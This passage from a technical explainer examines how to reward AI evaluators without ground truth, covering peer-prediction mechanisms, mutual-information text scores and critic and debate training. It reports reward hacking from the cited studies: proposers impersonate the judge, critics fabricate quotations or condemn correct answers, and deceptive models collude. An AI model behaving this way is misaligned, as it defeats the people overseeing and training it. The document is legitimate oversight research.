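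The designer in Miller and colleagues' method also needs to know all the probabilities in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking each agent for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The score is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. If 30% of agents blame the postcode when everyone had predicted 15%, that answer scores ln(30/15), or about 0.69. If the other 70% blame low income, against a predicted 85%, that answer scores ln(70/85), or about −0.19.

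An agent that blames the postcode can treat its own opinion as some evidence that others share it, so it expects that answer to be more common than the whole group predicts, even if it knows it is in a minority. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that Prelec's guarantee requires infinitely many agents, although later variants work with small groups.

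### A small model that scores larger ones

Language models can supply the forecasts when the reports are long texts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the following procedure:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The program picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it.
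4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The program repeats this for every pairing of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's payments as a source.

The source earns ln 2.5, or 0.92, if its answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. Answers in the experiments were typically 300–1,000 words long, so the probability of any exact text was tiny, but the payment depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

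The expert needs to recognise how one answer relates to another, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. A well-informed source can help it recognise these relationships. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but a person who fails to solve it can't help anyone predict the correct solution.

The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers and forecasts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. The program doesn't need the prior as an input.

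The second theorem allows the agents to have different priors, as long as all the priors come independently from the same population and two limits hold. One limit, I₀, caps how much one answer can change the log probability of another. The other, L₀, caps how far two agents' log probabilities for the same answer can differ. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by deviating from honesty if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

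(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The result applies to a slightly different version of the procedure, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

These pools are much larger than anyone has used. If I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires 1,474 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires roughly 1.6 million of each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller pools may still work, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

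### What happened in training

Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. Four copies of the model acted as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the training didn't use the correct answers.

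This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Peer prediction with the tiny expert also worked better than the more common approach of asking a model to judge each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

A separate test compared how well direct judging and peer prediction distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. A direct judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. This may be because a weak expert relies more on the source's answer than an expert that can solve the problem alone, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage.

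The same pattern makes larger experts a poor choice. In a test of whether scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Correlations between a graded score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but the negative result is still a failure, because wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

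The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. That makes the method hard to set up in a field where nobody can check any answers, which may be the case for explanations of a model's decisions.

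### What the payment measures

Mutual information measures how much one report tells a reader about another. For reports X and Y, it is the average of

ln(p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))),

where p(x, y) is the probability of seeing the two reports together. If the expert's probabilities are correct, this is also the source's average payment.

Suppose A and B each investigate many refusals, and each blames income as often as the postcode. Their findings agree 80% of the time, and B reports truthfully.

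| What A does with its findings | How often A's report matches B's | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Reports them | 80% | 0.193 |
| Replaces half of them with coin tosses | 65% | 0.046 |
| Always blames income | 50% | 0 |
| Always reports the opposite | 20% | 0.193 |

The data-processing inequality is the general rule behind the table. If A alters its finding without learning anything more about B's, the mutual information between their reports can't rise. Vagueness, omissions and random errors therefore never increase the payment. But reversing every report doesn't lower the payment, because a reader who knows that A always says the opposite can recover A's finding.

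Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a related measure that needs no probabilities from an expert. One model answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. The program splits the questions into two batches and counts how often each pair of discriminators gave each combination of labels. For each batch, it calculates the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table:

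(times both said correct × times both said incorrect) − (times only the first said correct × times only the second did).

Each discriminator's payment from the pair is the product of the two determinants.

The same formula works for labels such as "income" and "postcode". Suppose A and B label eight refusals in two batches of four. If they always agree and use each label twice per batch, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 and the payment is 4 × 4 = 16. If they both label every refusal "income", each determinant is 0 × 4 − 0 = 0, so the payment is 0 even though they agree. If A reverses all its labels in the first case, both determinants become −4 and the payment is still 16.

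Chen and colleagues prove that, with at least two discriminators and four questions, truthful labelling maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. They assume that the questions come from one distribution, that each discriminator treats them all the same way, and that private judgments are independent given the true answer. They also assume that each judgment is a simple yes or no. Real evidence comes in degrees, so a discriminator has to choose how strong its suspicion must be before it says "postcode". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* derives the conditions under which agents have no reason to change this threshold.

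In the experiments, three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of their labels to increase their payments, while their weights stayed fixed. Their majority vote was right on 87.0% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 70.7% in MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The best alternative methods reached 78.0% and 60.0%. Part of the gain came from weak discriminators catching up with a strong one. The best single discriminator had scored 82.9% and 62.7% before the game, and the vote improved on those scores by about 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, the vote was right only 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

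### Tests of text scores under manipulation

Mutual information can also score a text against a reference written by someone else. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (August 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues compared such scores with grades from language-model judges on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They altered texts in two ways. Degradations, such as deleting every other sentence, removed information and should lower the score. Manipulations, such as appending filler or making every claim more extreme, added no information and should not raise it.

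| Method | Degradations it failed to penalise, out of 37 | Manipulations that raised the score, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, claim by claim | 3 | 0 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 10 | 26 |

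The claim-by-claim method splits the reference into single claims and uses a language model to judge whether the text supports each one. The score is the text's support for these claims minus its support for claims from an unrelated reference. A remark that would fit any case adds nothing to the score, because it supports both sets of claims equally. In the loan case, an agent that gave "the applicant was a poor risk" as its reason for every refusal would score close to zero.

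The design of the evaluation method seems to matter more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but robust when it only answered the narrow questions in the mutual-information method. Judges also gave higher scores to some texts written with less information. When a helper model rewrote medical answers using only the question or similarly limited context, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose by 1.18 standard deviations. The mutual-information methods sometimes failed to detect such rewrites but never significantly raised their scores.

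Judges agreed more closely with people, though. On two sets of student peer reviews, GPT-5 mini's grades correlated with human ratings at 0.54 and 0.63, compared with 0.20 and 0.47 for the claim-by-claim method.

Insensitivity may explain some of the resistance to manipulation. A method passed a manipulation test if the researchers found no statistically significant increase in its score, and such an increase is harder to detect when the score is noisy. The whole-text method passed all 30 of these tests but also failed to detect 15 degradations. The claim-by-claim method failed to detect only three, so insensitivity is a less likely explanation for its results.

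The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information, which these methods only estimate. If the estimate's average error never exceeds ε, a manipulation can gain at most 2ε, but unfamiliar texts could make ε large. The tests also used a fixed list of manipulations, whereas a model in training can search for new ones. Only two of the seven datasets used other participants' texts as references. The other five used trusted references, which a designer who needs peer prediction doesn't have.

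### Letting the last report stand in for the truth

Srinivasan and colleagues also sketch a self-resolving version of their deliberation mechanism for cases with no outcome. After reading each report, the principal records an updated belief, and the process then stops with a small, fixed probability. The last recorded belief stands in for the truth, so each expert earns a reward for moving the principal's belief towards it.

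The chance of stopping has to be small because the last expert's report is scored against itself. Suppose the payment treats the final belief as the true probability. Expert A believes 0.7 and expects later reports to average 0.7 whatever it writes. If A is last, a more extreme report earns more. A's best report is therefore about 0.72 with a 10% chance of stopping after each report, and 0.702 with a 1% chance. Paying the last expert a flat fee instead would remove this incentive to exaggerate.

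Srinivasan and colleagues expect rationales to make the mechanism more secure, since later experts can read a misleading argument and correct it. That requires at least one later expert to recognize the error. If they all find the same false account convincing, the final belief will match that account and the mechanism will pay them for it.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a final reference to training. Three small models answered maths problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. The program measured how much each earlier answer raised the probability that the model that wrote it would produce the last answer, and used the result to set the size of that model's training update. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

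This is weak evidence for peer-prediction payments, because the score did not act as a reward. Feng and colleagues trained each model to repeat its own answer and gave more weight to answers with low scores. They say this corrects misaligned answers more strongly, but their formula makes those answers more likely, so it is unclear why the weighting helps.

### How a shared mistake can earn the full reward

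Payments based on mutual information make it unprofitable to always give the same answer, but agents can still profit by both relying on the wrong evidence. Suppose A and B can see at a glance whether an applicant's income looks low, and half the applicants' incomes do. If both blame income whenever it looks low and the postcode otherwise, their reports always match. Their mutual information is then ln 2, or 0.693, compared with only 0.193 for honest investigation in the earlier example. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the agents are reporting something else they both saw rather than altering their findings.

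Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. They consider mechanisms that pay agents based only on their reports and are designed without knowing how the evidence is distributed. For every such mechanism, there is a situation in which all agents earn more by reporting an irrelevant cue that takes no effort to observe than by doing the work and telling the truth. In the proof, the cue and the real evidence follow the same statistical pattern, so the mechanism pays the same for either, but only the real evidence takes effort to obtain.

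Models trained alike can reach this result without any agreement to collude. Suppose the lender's model refuses some people with low incomes because of their postcodes, and some people with ordinary incomes because their loans are too large for them. Each batch of four refusals contains:

- a low income, where income decided the refusal
- a low income, where the postcode did
- an ordinary income, where income decided it
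- an ordinary income, where the postcode did

Ten models have learned from similar texts that a low income is the natural reason for a refusal. In each batch of four cases, they give income as the reason for the first two and the postcode for the last two. Half their answers are wrong, but any two of them always agree, so Chen and colleagues' formula pays them the full 16 points over two batches. An eleventh model investigates and labels every case correctly. In each batch, it agrees with any of the others on one "income" and one "postcode" and disagrees on the other two cases. Each determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so it earns nothing.

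The result is similar in Qiu and colleagues' procedure. The lender's model refused the second applicant because of the postcode, but an expert might give a 0.6 probability that the target will cite income. That probability might rise to 0.9 if the source cites income and fall to 0.3 if the source cites the postcode. The false account then scores 0.41 and the true one scores −0.69. The ten models may even be sincere, all believing the same plausible but false causal account, and peer prediction can at best reward an agent for reporting what it believes.

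Evidence from other tasks suggests that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated so strongly that 30 estimates from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others there, so choosing different developers may not help much. Using a different kind of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions.

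Deliberate collusion is also a risk. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. When a 7-billion-parameter model acted as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say protection against collusion remains an unsolved problem.

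### Reducing the reward for shared mistakes

Peers often agree on the truth. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents scored one another's answers, and these scores correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on school maths problems. The agents' scores for their own answers on TruthfulQA correlated with accuracy at only 0.54. Familiarity with these well-known tests may have helped, and nobody has shown that models are as reliable about the causes of their decisions.

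A designer can also avoid rewarding agents for repeating information they all have. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the predicting model a synopsis that all agents share before measuring what a report adds. In the loan case, the synopsis could be the application form. Suppose an expert that has read the form already gives a 0.9 probability that the target will blame income. If the source's report also blames income and leaves that probability at 0.9, the source earns ln(0.9/0.9), which is zero.

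This works only for cues that the designer can write down. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls the general technique, conditional mutual information, a partial solution. A habit that the models picked up in training won't appear on the application form, and if the expert doesn't know about it, agents that share the habit still earn a reward for agreeing.

While the lender's model is still available, it also helps to give agents different things to investigate. If their findings agree, the agreement is then more likely to come from what the model does than from what the agents assumed beforehand. The agents would still need an incentive to report what they found instead of the obvious guess.

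Checking a few reports against a trusted source can give people a reason to report honestly. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the peer-payment mechanisms they examined, a designer who makes such checks can replace the peer payments with a flat fee for every unchecked report without needing more checks. They had already used this system successfully for three years to motivate students in a large class to grade one another's work.

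In the earlier game, which paid 2 points for matching reports and fined agents 10 points for false ones, the auditor had to check just over 30% of cases to stop joint guessing. If a flat fee replaces the matching payment, checking just over 10% is enough, because an agent that switches to the truth bears only the 1-point cost of finding it.

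## How should a critic be rewarded for finding flaws?

Peer prediction rewards agents whose reports fit together, but a critic's job is to disagree when the proposer's answer or rationale has a real flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that critic models from 2022 and 2024 helped people find mistakes in summaries and code but also reported problems that didn't exist. A critic's reward therefore has to discourage both missed flaws and false alarms.

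In the loan case, a flaw could be a bad justification, such as one that misstates the lender's limit, or a false causal account, such as one that attributes the refusal to low income when the postcode caused it. The formulas below apply to both. The experiments all test critics of answers, solutions or written work, so they are relevant to whether a decision is right, but not to why a model made it.

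### When to raise an objection

Suppose a proposer writes that low income caused a refusal, and a critic believes with probability p that this account is false. The critic earns b for flagging a real flaw, loses c for a false alarm, and gets nothing if it stays silent. The expected payment for a flag is

pb − (1 − p)c,

which is positive when

p > c / (b + c).

If the reward and the penalty are equal, the critic flags any account that it thinks is more likely false than true. If the penalty is three times the reward, it flags only accounts that it is more than 75% sure are false. With no penalty, it flags everything, so its flags carry no information.

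A designer can choose the threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If missing a false account does four times as much harm as a false alarm, c should be a quarter of b, so that the critic flags any account it believes is more than 20% likely to be false. Penalizing the critic by a further amount m for each flaw it misses lowers the threshold to c/(b + c + m).

The penalty also affects whether the critic investigates. Suppose half of all accounts are false, b is 1, and an investigation always reveals the truth.

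| Penalty for a false alarm | Best expected payment without investigating | Expected payment after investigating | Gain from investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, by flagging everything | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, by flagging everything | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0, by either choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, by flagging nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Too large a penalty can remove this incentive again. If even a thorough investigation leaves the critic only 70% sure, it will never flag anything when the penalty is 3, so it has no reason to investigate.

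### Flags and probabilities

A flag shows only that the critic's belief is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a critic who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure submit the same report. Like the zero-one rule, payment for flags is therefore a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one.

Under Brier's rule, the critic instead states its probability that the flaw is real, which is equivalent to deciding whether to flag at every possible threshold. Suppose the designer draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, pays the critic 1 − t for flagging a real flaw and charges it t for a false alarm. The critic reports a probability r, and a program flags the account whenever t is below r. Averaged over all thresholds, the critic receives r − r²/2 if the flaw is real and −r²/2 if it isn't. Doubling both amounts, then subtracting 1 from the first, gives Brier's penalties, −(1 − r)²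 and −r². The critic can't affect whether the flaw is real, so its incentives are the same under both schemes.

Probabilities are more useful than flags when an auditor can't check every account. An auditor limited to 20 reruns can check the 20 accounts that the critic doubts most, whereas flags don't rank the accounts. But with either method, as with any scored forecast, the critic's payment doesn't depend on its reasons.

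Both also require someone to establish whether the flaw was real. If nobody can, a designer may use the judge's verdict instead, but then the critic has to consider what the judge will believe.

### How the judge changes the threshold

Suppose the judge rejects 90% of flawed answers when the critic points out the flaw, but also rejects 40% of sound answers when the critic invents a flaw. If the critic approves the answer, the judge rejects 20% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. The table shows how confident the critic must be that an answer is flawed before objecting earns a higher expected reward than approving.

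| What the critic's reward depends on | The critic objects when its belief in a flaw exceeds |
|---|---|
| The judge rejecting the answer | 0%, so it always objects |
| The critic's own verdict matching the truth | 50% |
| The judge's verdict matching the truth | 30% |
| A mixed-sum rule that uses the truth | 33% |
| The same mixed-sum rule, using the judge's verdict | 9% |

(Under the mixed-sum rule here, the critic gains 1 point for a successful objection, loses 1 for a failed one, and loses 1 for approving a wrong answer.)

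If the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer, inventing an objection to a sound answer earns the reward 40% of the time, while approving it earns the reward 10% of the time. The critic therefore objects even when it is certain that the answer is right. Under the other reward rules, the threshold for objecting depends on how gullible the judge is, except where the reward depends only on the truth.

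### The opposite of the proposer's reward

The simplest design gives the proposer a reward of r and the critic a reward of 1 − r. It works without knowing the true answers, and it rewards the critic for finding the objection that most damages the answer. The next section examines whether this design makes honesty an equilibrium.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class in this way on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) The same model played both roles under different prompts. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen during training and could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising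 a stronger one.

For each problem, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote a critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers.

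| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic improved peak accuracy at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this estimate is too confident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

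The bigger difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts correlated steadily less with the truth.

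With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy remained near its peak. This helps a designer who lacks true answers and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But learning was slower, partly because half of each batch trained the critic and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

### Critics that persuade without finding flaws

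These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured lengthy arguments. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

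A word limit is a crude remedy, since it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The limit also did not make the critic honest. Under the default prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way when instructed to argue against every solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

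Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept in principle that a critic may lie if that makes the proposer more accurate, because they plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. In one experiment that supports this view, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

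That reasoning doesn't carry over to a protocol meant to produce explanations. Someone who wants to know why the lender's model refused an applicant may need to read the critic's argument that the postcode was to blame. If the critic learns to blame the postcode whenever doing so persuades a judge, that argument is useless as an explanation, even if the pressure improves the proposer's answers.

A rebuttal from the proposer can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed by fabricating quotations and claiming the proposer had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had no such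 advantage.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a more serious failure, in which critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that the proposal appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weaker of two judges became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

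Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, probably because the training program compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. If a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones, correct solutions still score above average. The judge can therefore reject most correct solutions and still rank the attempts well enough for the proposer to learn.

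The two teams used quite different set-ups:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard for the untrained model | Harder part of MATH, a standard test set |
| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
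| Last to speak | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for most of training | Fell |

The length limit may explain much of the difference. A cap of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, several times Kenton and colleagues' longest limit, and their own critic took over when it could write freely. Wells and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic having the last word and no incentive to be honest, but both conditions also applied in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so they can't be the whole explanation.

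The difficulty of the problems may also matter. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to find, so learning to sound convincing could be an easier way to win. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' plots come from a single random seed.

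Wells and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, which would restore the c in the threshold formula. The second is to have both sides submit their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can save an attack until the other can't answer it. They don't know whether such repairs would make the protocol robust or just lead critics to subtler tricks.

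### Does the critic need training?

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training a model against a frozen critic that only followed a prompt worked no better than training it without a critic. They therefore consider it essential to train the model and critic together, although a frozen critic would take less compute.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, logic and proof problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. They simulated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions, but choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference.

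Choosing the best of several solutions can exploit a weakness in the judge only if one of them happens to contain the right trick, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one problem and repeat it on thousands of others, as the impersonating proposer did. A fixed critic might not adapt to such tricks, but a critic in training could learn to expose them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

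### Rewards tied to the truth

If true answers are available for some training cases, a designer can give the critic 1 point for correctly judging an answer and 0 otherwise. The critic should then object whenever it thinks a flaw is more likely than not. Kenton and colleagues tested this reward on solutions from a frozen model, and the critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well on new problems. This shows that the critic model could criticise more accurately than it did in the contest.

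*MADA-RL* (2026) adjusts this reward so that critics learn most from cases where others fail. Several models answer a question, and the critic reads their responses before giving its own answer. The main part of its training signal is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, 0 if it is wrong − the share of the other answers that were right).

If only a quarter of the other answers were right, a correct critic gets 1.5 and an incorrect one gets −0.5. If all the others were right, the rewards are 0 and −2. Being right is worth 2 points more than being wrong in both cases, so the critic's best answer doesn't change. But the training update does change, because it strongly reinforces a critic that corrects a common mistake and doesn't reinforce one that repeats a correct consensus.

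A critic can earn these rewards without giving a useful reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tried rewarding the critic when the judge reached the true verdict after reading its critique. Under this scheme, the critic benefits from confirming correct answers as well as exposing wrong ones, and it has to make its case clearly.

Training progressed slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. When the verdict doesn't change, good and bad critiques earn the same reward. According to Elasky and colleagues, a better critic also helps only if the judge checks its claims, even when there is no training.

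This reward also lets a critic persuade the judge by any means that works. A critic that is sure the postcode decided a refusal could convince a sceptical judge by inventing a second piece of evidence, and it would still receive the full reward because the verdict was true.

### Mixed-sum rewards

*When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) proposes a compromise between competition and cooperation. When the critic disagrees with the proposer, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains or loses if they are right. The critic can therefore approve a correct answer without losing, and the two can't gain by agreeing on a wrong one.

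If each gain and loss is 1 point (b = c = m = 1 in the earlier formula) and points are awarded according to the truth, the critic objects when p exceeds one third. If the judge's verdict determines the points instead, the critic has much more reason to object, because some invented objections succeed. In the example above, the threshold falls to 9%. If the judge accepts more than 45% of invented objections, there is no threshold and the critic objects to everything, as it would in a pure contest.

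Elasky and colleagues haven't yet trained models with this rule. Kenton and colleagues ran a related test in which debates could end in a draw. The results were no better than without a critic, but a draw isn't the same as a joint penalty for error.

### Rewards for a better revision

Another approach is to let the proposer revise its answer after reading the critique, and to reward the critic according to the result. The critic then has a reason to write something the proposer can use.

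The proposer's response sets the threshold. Suppose an objection leads the proposer to repair a wrong answer with probability f and to ruin a right one with probability h, while approval leaves the answer unchanged. If the critic earns 1 point when the final answer is right, objecting changes its expected reward by pf − (1 − p)h. It should therefore object when

p > h / (f + h).

This has the same form as the flagging threshold, with f as the reward and h as the penalty. If the proposer rarely makes good use of objections, the critic does best by staying silent.

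Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards of this kind on school maths problems:

- 1 point if the revised answer is right
- the change in correctness, which is 1 for a repair, −1 for a ruined answer and 0 otherwise
- 1 point for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 otherwise

The change in correctness gives the critic the same incentives as the first reward, because the two differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't affect. The last reward deducts only 0.2 points for ruining a right answer, so the critic should object even when an error is less likely. If objections repair 60% of wrong answers and ruin 20% of right ones, then under the first two rewards the critic should object when the original answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Under the last reward, it should object when that chance is above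 about 6%.

The results fit this pattern. Critics trained on the first two rewards were too conservative, protecting right answers but prompting few repairs. Critics trained on the last reward were too aggressive. They prompted more repairs but also ruined more right answers. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of either right or wrong answers but worsened its judgment of the other kind. Xi and colleagues conclude that rewarding revision alone doesn't teach a critic to tell good answers from bad.

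The solution has two stages. In stage one, the critic earns a point for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In stage two, it earns a point if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 for judging the original correctly. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its behaviour at the end of stage one.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both proposer and critic, accuracy on MATH was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with the best critic trained on revision alone, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 75.7%, 81.4% and 87.7%. Accuracy rose much less on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, from 63.4% to 65.8%.

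Tests with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on MATH show what each part contributes:

| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | How often the critic judged the original correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best critic trained on revision alone | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, without the 0.2 reward and the penalty for drifting | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

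Each stage helps, but the order of the stages seems to matter less than rewarding correct judgment at some stage. Stage two includes this reward and achieves most of the improvement on its own. Every version needs correct answers for training, so the method can't train a critic to judge questions whose answers nobody can check.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that revises its answer after criticism. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score for staying wrong as for abandoning a right answer. *ReCrit* instead gives 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. On three sets of science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, whereas rewarding only the final answer had little effect. A proposer trained this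 way should abandon fewer right answers, which would also make it safer for a critic to object when unsure.

### Critiques that the proposer can use

Essays and research reports often have no true answer to compare with the revision. A designer can ask a judge whether the revision is better, but a capable proposer may improve its work without using the critique.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on a writing test by asking Qwen3-8B to revise the same first drafts with different kinds of feedback. The first drafts scored 72.33 on average.

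| Feedback | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique from the untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for how good the critique looked | 1.90 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for the improvement | 2.11 |
| Critique from a critic trained with Kim and colleagues' reward | 2.78 |

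About a third of the best critic's apparent improvement would therefore have happened without any critique. Revisions based on a critique of a different draft were worse than revisions made with no critique, so the content of the feedback mattered.

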